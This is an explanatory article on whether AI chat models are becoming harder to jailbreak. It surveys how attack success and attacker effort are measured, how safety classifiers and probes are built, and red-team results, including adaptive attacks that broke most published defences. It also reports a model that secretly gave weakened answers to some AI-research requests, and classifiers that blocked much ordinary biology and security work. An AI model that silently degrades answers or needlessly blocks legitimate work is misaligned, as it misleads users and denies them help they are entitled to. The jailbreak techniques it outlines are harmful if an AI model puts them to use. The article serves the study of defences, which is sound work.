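# Are AI chat models getting harder to jailbreak?

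## What a jailbreak is and how its difficulty is measured

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chat model to get past its safeguards and produce output the developer meant to block. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't want them to answer certain questions, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous or how to write ransomware. They train the models to decline such requests and put filters around them, but some users try to get the answers anyway. Developers, universities and governments also employ red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Most public evidence on how hard jailbreaking is comes from red teams.

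### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into another prompt, P′, and sends P′ instead. The model returns a response R, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether R fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares R with P rather than P′ because the attacker may have disguised the request so heavily that a good answer to P′ no longer answers P.

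In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to violate its developer's policy. Writers often confuse this with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides hostile instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The victim is then usually the user. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which introduces a scoring system for jailbreaks, treats the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters because training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does little to stop it from complying with a harmful request that the user types.

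Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and retrain it not to refuse. Basic techniques do this cheaply, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Xu and colleagues leave retraining out of their account of jailbreaks, as do Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. That seems right, because someone who can alter the model doesn't need to find a clever prompt. The ease of retraining a model therefore doesn't show how easy it is to jailbreak.

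Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work on. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a method that repeatedly gets harmful and accurate information out of a model, which he compares to a recipe. This is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Someone trying to build a weapon has many questions, so a model would be less useful to them if each question needed a new jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research group FAR.AI, sets the threshold for "most" at 75% of the requests in a subject.

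### What a request passes through

Deployed chat products usually combine the model with other safeguards. An input classifier, a separate model, reads the prompt first and may block it. Otherwise the prompt reaches the chat model, which has learned through refusal training to decline harmful requests. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier reads the answer and can stop it before the user sees it. The developer also monitors accounts and may later ban a user who shows a pattern of suspicious prompts. Anthropic lists classifiers, safety training, offline monitoring and access controls among the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5. Some developers are adding checks between these points. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a newspaper guide of November 2026, that OpenAI is building classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt it.

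If the input classifier, the model and the output classifier each missed one attack in ten, independently of one another, one attack in a thousand would get through all three. But a disguise that fools one layer may well fool the next, so the true figure would lie between one in a thousand and one in ten. A test of the model alone is therefore a poor guide to the full product, and a success rate means little unless the tester states which of the two they attacked.

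Filters also block some harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its classifiers, which means they also block requests that merely come close to the dangerous kind. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened this margin, accepting more false positives so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. Any developer can make jailbreaks rarer by having its model refuse more, but a model that refused everything would be useless. Xu and colleagues warn that a defence which returns safe-looking, empty answers can score well on existing benchmarks.

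The main classes of attack appeared between 2022 and 2024. Role-play came first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users asked it to answer as a character with no rules. In 2023 researchers published attacks that disguise the text of a request, for example with ciphers or little-used languages. Other researchers automated attacks that year, using programs to search for effective prompts or a second language model to write and revise them. By 2024 attackers were also using long conversations and long prompts. Microsoft described a technique that begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one, and other attacks fill a long prompt with invented examples of compliance. Xu and colleagues list 34 named attacks from 2023 to 2025, most of which elaborate on these ideas.

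### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The most common measure of difficulty is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that produce the forbidden output under stated test conditions. If a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, the ASR is 2%. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 of which used ASR alone to evaluate attacks.

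Chouldechova and colleagues point out that studies add up their results differently. Some give the attacker one try per request. Others allow several and count the attack as successful if any try works, which can produce a far higher success rate for the same attack on the same model.

The simplest case shows how much higher. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest. Then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

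1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

If a developer cuts the single-try ASR, p, from 2% to 0.5%, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds 39% of the time instead of 87%. That is a real gain, but the attacker can cancel it by making 400 tries, which is not much more trouble if a program makes them.

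Real attempts are not independent, though, so repeated attempts can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. One reason is that some requests are much easier to get through than others. Two models with the same single-try ASR can therefore differ widely under repeated attempts. Suppose both have a single-try ASR of 2%. On model A, every request has a 2% chance of working on each try. On model B, one request in fifty always works and the rest never do. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker has broken about 87% of the requests on model A and still only 2% on model B.

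Actual models fall somewhere between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and keep the tries at any one request independent. For large k they derive

ASR after k tries ≈ 1 − C × k^(−α)

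where C and α are constants that depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. The share of requests still unbroken now shrinks as a power of k, which is much slower than in the simple formula. With the values Feng and colleagues chose for one simulation, a single-try ASR of 9% grows to about 74% after 100 tries. If every request had the same 9% chance, it would be above 99.9%.

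Feng and colleagues then measured three automated attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Both target models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are small and old, so the success rates are no guide to current flagship models. But the results show that a one-try test can rank attacks wrongly for an attacker who keeps trying. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse on one try than an attack written by a specially trained model. By 15 tries the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other.

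They also tested predicting the result of 1,000 tries by estimating each request's chance of success from 100 tries and putting that estimate into the simple formula. These predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were never too high, whereas their own method was off by 1.7 points. The simple approach predicts too low because some requests that can succeed don't do so in 100 tries, and the tester then estimates their chance as zero. A request with a true chance of 0.5%, for example, will show no success in 100 tries about 61% of the time, although 1,000 tries would almost certainly produce at least one.

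The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, that the attacker doesn't adapt, and that nobody interrupts him. If a hundred prompts are variations on one idea, a model that resists the idea will probably resist them all, and the attacker learns little more than he would from one try. A skilled attacker does better than the formula predicts because he reads each refusal and revises his prompt. Such an adaptive attack is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, unlike a static attack, which the attacker fixes in advance and runs unchanged against every model. If the developer bans the account after the thirtieth suspicious prompt, the attacker can't send the other seventy, or at least has to open a new account first.

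### Measures of effort

ASR measures how often an attack succeeds with a fixed amount of effort. Another way to measure difficulty is by how much effort an attacker needs to reach a given level of success.

AISI measures difficulty in expert hours, the time skilled red-teamers need to find a working jailbreak. It counts only a universal jailbreak whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In the best-known result, the time rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. Hours are closer than a percentage to what might put off a real attacker, but Davies himself calls the metric "pretty rough". A team can come fresh to a given model only once, so each figure is a single measurement of something that may vary widely. The team also gains experience from year to year, which by itself would make an unchanged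 model look weaker. And AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, though nobody has measured how much longer.

Timm and colleagues instead estimate the cost to jailbreak, which is the expected amount of money an attacker must spend to find a universal jailbreak with a given toolkit. Part of the reason, FAR.AI explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. A common toolkit allows comparison between companies.

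The toolkit holds 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of these at random. Their imagined attacker takes the candidates one at a time, tries each on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Each survivor goes through a longer test, of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that works on 75% of them. Roughly, then,

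cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

In a hypothetical case, an attempt costs 3 cents, one candidate in 20 passes the first screen, and one in 200 is universal. The attacker makes 8 attempts with every candidate and 95 more with each one that passes, an average of 12.75 per candidate. Finding a universal one takes 200 candidates on average, which comes to 2,550 attempts, or $76.50. Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful candidates are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick expose only one weakness.

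When no candidate succeeds, the formula has no finite answer, so testers report a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on what an attacker would have to spend if the pool contains a universal jailbreak. This bound depends on the length of the search as well as the strength of the model. A tester who ran ten times as many candidates and still found nothing would report a bound about ten times as high for the same safeguards.

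Timm and colleagues present their dollar figures, which differ more than a hundredfold between leading models, as a relative measure, not an absolute price. This caution is warranted because the figures cover only the developer's charges for using the model, not the labour of building the toolkit or any accounts lost to bans. The toolkit also contains only static attacks.

The crudest measure is whether red-teamers found any universal jailbreak. AISI had found one in every system it had tested by the time it wrote its report, which covers models released up to October 2025. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible because the models are different and AISI's experts devise new attacks for each system. A yes-or-no measure cannot show improvement as long as testers keep finding universal jailbreaks, and when they find none, it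 may only be because the search was short or the attacks were familiar.

Two attacks can have similar ASRs but require different amounts of effort, because ASR is measured at a fixed number of tries and effort at a fixed success rate. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, two attacks had broken 97.6% and 98.7% of requests after 1,000 tries at each request, but one needed about 50% more tries than the other to reach 95% (484 versus 320).

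Improved safeguards can also change one measure while barely affecting another. If a developer blocks every attack that has circulated in public, the ASR on a static test built from those attacks drops to almost zero, but an expert who invents new attacks may need no more time than before. If the developer instead adds a strong classifier for biology alone, the time an expert needs to jailbreak the model on biology could rise from minutes to a working day, while the ASR over a broad list of harmful requests, few of them about biology, would barely change. Any claim that jailbreaking has become harder therefore has to specify the measure and the kind of attacker.

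People who have looked at the evidence hold three views. Some think jailbreaking is getting harder, because jailbreaking the best-defended models now takes experts hours, when it used to take minutes. Others think attackers are keeping pace by inventing more sophisticated methods each time defenders make progress. A third group thinks published success rates cannot show a trend in either direction, because the studies differ in their attacks, requests, judges and the number of tries they allow.

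## The case that jailbreaks are getting harder

People who think jailbreaking is getting harder argue that, on the best-defended systems and on the subjects that worry developers most, a working attack now takes far more skill and time than it did in 2024. They don't claim that anyone has built a model that can't be jailbroken, and Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), calls full robustness "probably impossible". The main evidence comes from UK AISI's tests and from Anthropic's experiments with safety classifiers.

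### Ten minutes and seven hours

The rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours comes from a comparison that UK AISI published in December 2025 of two unnamed systems released between 2024 and 2025. Its red-teamers tried to get both systems to answer requests about misusing biology. A publicly available attack worked on the earlier system, but the team had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one. That took about 40 times the effort, and the two attacks worked about equally well.

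The change in the kind of work may matter more than the number, because far fewer people can invent an attack than can find a public one online and copy it. The same change also makes the ratio hard to interpret. Ten minutes is the time it takes to look up a known trick and apply it. If the developer of the earlier system had blocked that one trick, the experts might have needed an hour, or five. So the comparison doesn't give a rate of progress that can be projected forward.

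The comparison also covers only two systems, one team of experts and one subject, biology, which is among the most heavily defended, and AISI saw much less progress in other subjects. AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both systems, so some of the gap could be a difference between companies rather than a change over time. Davies reports that the latest models from different developers took his team anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. AISI also cautions that it measured how often the systems complied, not whether their answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

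AISI counts seven hours as progress, even though a determined attacker can spare a working day, because safeguards delay misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so badly defended systems will eventually be able to do what only the best can do now. If the best systems are hard to misuse in the meantime, governments and companies have time to prepare after defenders see a dangerous ability coming and before attackers can use it cheaply. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". By this argument, a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can break it, provided it keeps most attackers out while the best systems are still ahead.

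AISI credits the progress to more safety training (such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment), real-time monitoring (such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers), and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ordinary refusal training leaves a model to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers, while deliberative alignment teaches it the rules directly. First, a model with the relevant safety policy in its prompt answers a large set of requests and refers to the policy in its reasoning. A judge model selects the examples that apply the policy well, and OpenAI trains the new model on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy. During reinforcement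 learning, a judge with access to the policy then rewards answers that follow it. A model trained this way can work out what a disguised request is for and check it against a rule, even if the disguise resembles nothing in its training. The method is also meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, since the policy covers what the model should help with. But the model under attack still decides whether to answer, so an attacker who can mislead its reasoning can get an answer.

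### How safety classifiers are built and run

A classifier moves part of the decision to a separate model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one, starting from a constitution, a written list of rules for what users may and may not ask for. For chemical weapons, permitted requests include explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden ones include how to obtain or purify restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are meant to limit false positives, because a classifier trained only on forbidden material could easily come to treat all chemistry as suspect.

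Anthropic then has a language model write many thousands of labelled examples. This model, which was trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse, writes requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Programs create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model, given descriptions of jailbreaking techniques, writes new attacks. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless requests.

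With these data it fine-tunes two language models, one as the input classifier and one as the output classifier. The output classifier has the harder task, because chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token (a word or part of a word) it has to estimate the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. Sharma and colleagues train it to minimise

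loss = λ × L(next token) + Σ L(y, p after t tokens)

where y is the label of the complete answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), p is the classifier's estimate after the first t tokens, and the sum runs over every position in the answer. Each term in the sum is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The other term rewards the classifier for predicting the next token, as ordinary language models do, which stabilises the training, and λ sets its weight.

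The product cuts an answer off at the first token whose estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds, one for each classifier, that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set while keeping false positives within fixed limits. One limit was that refusals could rise by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

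This design gives two reasons to think defences are improving. Anthropic can respond to a new danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new data, without retraining the chat model. Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers generally improved with their size, the amount of training data and the variety of ways that data was rewritten, so a developer can increase resistance by spending more.

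### Anthropic's experiments of 2025

Anthropic's most quoted results from 2025 come from two different systems. The claim that thousands of hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak is about a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it for prizes of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

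The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. They found that the best reports succeeded mostly by exploiting the automated grader rather than by defeating the classifiers, for example with very long answers that earned points through their length.

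When Anthropic announced the results, the programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Their simple model gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, which matches their most successful red-teamer. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another model. Someone with training in the field might need help with only two or three steps, so a partial jailbreak could be enough.

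Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts. These prompts worked 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one with ordinary refusal training, so refusal training alone made little difference. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low because many participants had watered down their questions to get past the classifiers.

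The prototype was impractical as a product, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a practical version to block chemical weapons content, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts using techniques left out of its training. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%, though the 86% is not typical because the testers had first discarded prompts that failed on an unguarded model. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. Because the test was static, it can't show how well the practical version would withstand people who adapt their attacks.

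In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

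Anthropic points to two conditions that made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those accounts found. Both points are fair, but the totals of several thousand hours make the systems look stronger than they were, because no single attacker spent nearly that long. The average was about 11 hours per person in the public challenge and 26 in the test of the prototype. The totals measure the combined effort of many people, whereas AISI's seven hours is the time one successful attack took.

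### The successor of 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking Anthropic's own earlier design. They found that it was vulnerable to attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone, because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer.

Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Without them, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the model with each of two such disguises, its accuracy fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive help from what is in effect a much weaker model. But the difference between the two results worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

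Their main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. It worked better than the pair of classifiers it replaced but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the larger one. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a check by the larger classifier, not to a refusal.

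The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the chat model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it writes. At each token the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(W · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This costs almost nothing, because the chat model has to compute the activations anyway. In a month of tests on real traffic the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

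A disguise that gets past one layer of defence tends to get past the next, and the probe may also help with this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues ran different detectors on the same jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. A probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers did.

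The researchers then had people attack each design, again for prize money. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
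| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The time participants took to find jailbreaks also suggests that jailbreaking is getting harder. They found four jailbreaks of the earlier design that worked on all eight questions, and reported taking 27 hours on average to find each. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

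These counts are too small to be strong evidence. If the final system had been as weak as the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together provide better evidence. They allowed 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier design's rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the designs protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and prizes partway through.

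The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with a small and a large classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system therefore doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. The tests do support the claim that people working for prize money found serious jailbreaks less often per attempt in the newer designs than in the earlier one.

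### Whether the extra difficulty comes from refusing more

One objection is that developers have made their models harder to jailbreak simply by making them refuse more. This was true of the prototype, which blocked nearly half of all traffic. If it also explained the later gains, each improvement would block more of users' requests, and progress would stop once users would tolerate no more.

Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate tests the objection. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier and the earlier design to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the exchange classifier still yielded high-risk jailbreaks at about half the rate. In that case, the extra resistance came from a better classifier and more computing, not from extra refusals.

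The headline refusal figures are less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the older number is an increase over the unguarded model in a sample of only 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic called it statistically insignificant in its own post. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

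An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose that one conversation in 200 concerns chemistry or biology that might set off a classifier. If the classifier refuses 0.05% of all conversations, and all of those are in this group, it refuses one in ten of the group. Most users would never notice, but a chemist would be refused often. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic in general.

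### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than it had given any earlier model. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the model's classifiers block as a precaution.

A classifier can guard against jailbreaks by leaving a margin, which means blocking requests that score well below the dangerous level. Suppose it scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), truly dangerous requests start at 70, and a certain disguise lowers any request's score by 10 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 65 upwards, an attacker can disguise a request that would normally score 70 so that it scores 60 and gets through. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same disguise works only for requests that would normally score below 50, and none of those are dangerous. But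 the lower threshold also blocks honest users' requests that score between 40 and 65.

In Anthropic's view, the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June all reached into the margin or ambiguous territory, but not the behaviour the safeguards exist to prevent. One of them had led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had suspended the model in response. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

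The margin blocks a lot of ordinary work. In cybersecurity, Anthropic blocks a large fraction of requests that it classes as low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. Ordinary debugging can also trigger the classifiers, and did so more often after a July 1 update added a classifier to stop one of the reported jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

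When the system blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and, by August, Opus 5 for biology. A false positive therefore usually results in a weaker answer, which is milder than the refusals in the 2025 experiments, but some automated work still fails as a result. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September 2026, notes that Fable 5 scored zero on tasks that triggered its safeguards in two benchmarks, one of computer use and one of business workflows.

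Users complained, and Anthropic says it wanted Fable 5.1 to address customer feedback on safeguards, among other subjects. Some of the sharpest criticism concerned a hidden restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests related to AI research without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics replied that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them that it won't.

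Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it expected to frustrate some users. It argues that the realistic alternative was to delay Fable 5's release by weeks or months while it developed more precise classifiers. It also argues that a broad block makes sense in biology because harmful and useful requests can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

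Anthropic also treats the wide margin as temporary and has begun to narrow it. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, these changes reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. With Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, not from a more accurate classifier.

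When Timm and colleagues failed to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in July 2026, the margin was still at its widest, so the result may partly reflect how much the system was blocking. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests. It also commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Neither announcement includes how long an expert needed to jailbreak the model before and after the change, so it is hard to tell how much of Fable 5's resistance came from better classifiers and how much from the wide margin.

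## The case that attackers keep pace

People who think attackers are keeping pace accept that some jailbreaks now take hours to find, but they expect each such gain to be temporary. A developer designs a defence against known attacks and tests it on similar ones, so it looks strong at release. Then somebody studies the defence, adapts the attack and gets through, the developer responds, and the cycle repeats. If that is right, a low attack success rate at launch mostly shows that nobody has seriously attacked the new defence yet.

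Attackers have the easier task. The developer must choose defences without knowing what people will try, and must stop every method that could work, whereas an attacker can examine the finished product and needs only one method. Once an expert posts a jailbreak online, anyone can copy it until the developer blocks it.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them.

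Nasr and colleagues blame the gap on how developers had tested their defences. Some had used a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models. Others had run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and hadn't adjusted it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that score each attempt and use the scores to write better ones, and they held a competition for more than 500 human attackers. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successes by hand.

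The type of defence made little difference. Two of the 12 add or mark text in the prompt to keep the model on its real task. The ASR against them was as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks but passed 95% under adaptive attack. For a model trained on examples of attacks, the ASR went from 2% to 96%. Four defences were separate filters, and the ASR exceeded 90% against three of them and reached 71% against the fourth. Another defence relies on a hidden check, and keeping its design secret helped only a little. The ASR was 76% when the attack program had no information about the check and 95% when it had the design.

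Researchers in image recognition had the same problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Other researchers regularly broke the published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of these images didn't protect it against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. Nasr and colleagues think developers of language models are repeating the old mistake. A model that has learned to recognise a collection of old jailbreaks may be little better at recognising new ones.

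The headline number is limited as evidence about jailbreaks because only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target them. Most of the others target prompt injection. The two jailbreak defences failed almost completely, with attack success rates of 98% and 100% on HarmBench requests, but neither is comparable to the full set of safeguards around a leading chat product.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense." They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) can overcome it in a day. That is the usual standard in computer security, but UK AISI uses a different one when it counts a seven-hour delay as progress. Some of the disagreement between the optimists and the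 pessimists is therefore about what a safeguard is for, which more test results won't settle.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, built a layered defence that was closer to a deployed product. They put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight chat model. Existing attacks had an ASR of 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use. They then designed an attack specifically for layered defences, which had an ASR of 71% on the same set.

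Another version of the attack, developed on a stand-in system without querying the target, succeeded on 33% of the requests. This lower figure may be more worrying, because account bans depend on the developer noticing repeated suspicious prompts, and an attacker who prepares elsewhere gives the developer much less to notice.

McKenzie and colleagues favoured the defence by setting the classifiers so strictly that they refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate the researchers call impractically high. But they also helped the attacker, who in the main test could see which layer had blocked each request. The classifiers were small general-purpose models given instructions and a few examples but no special training for the job. So the 71% doesn't predict how Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems would fare. It does show that a layered defence can hold existing attacks to a 0% success rate and still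 be easy to defeat with an attack designed around it.

The same worry applies to Anthropic's prize competitions. McKenzie and colleagues accept that these may represent attackers of low or medium skill well, but warn that a time-limited exercise could make a system seem much more secure than it is. Nasr and colleagues found that results also depend on the attacker. On a subset of their scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

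### The official tests of 2026

The argument applies to deployed products as well as research systems. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its December 2025 report, and in two more OpenAI models it tested in 2026.

The first was GPT-5.5, in the spring. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* confirms that the jailbreak worked on every such request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

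For the next model, AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. AISI reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

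Claude Fable 5 did better, as far as the public record shows. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards the model launched with, then tested them again after Anthropic added a classifier. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

| Date | Model | Tester | Subject | Access | Expert time | Result | Account by |
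|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | Not given | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak; final fix not verified | The Decoder, Digital Watch |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | Grey-box | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI |
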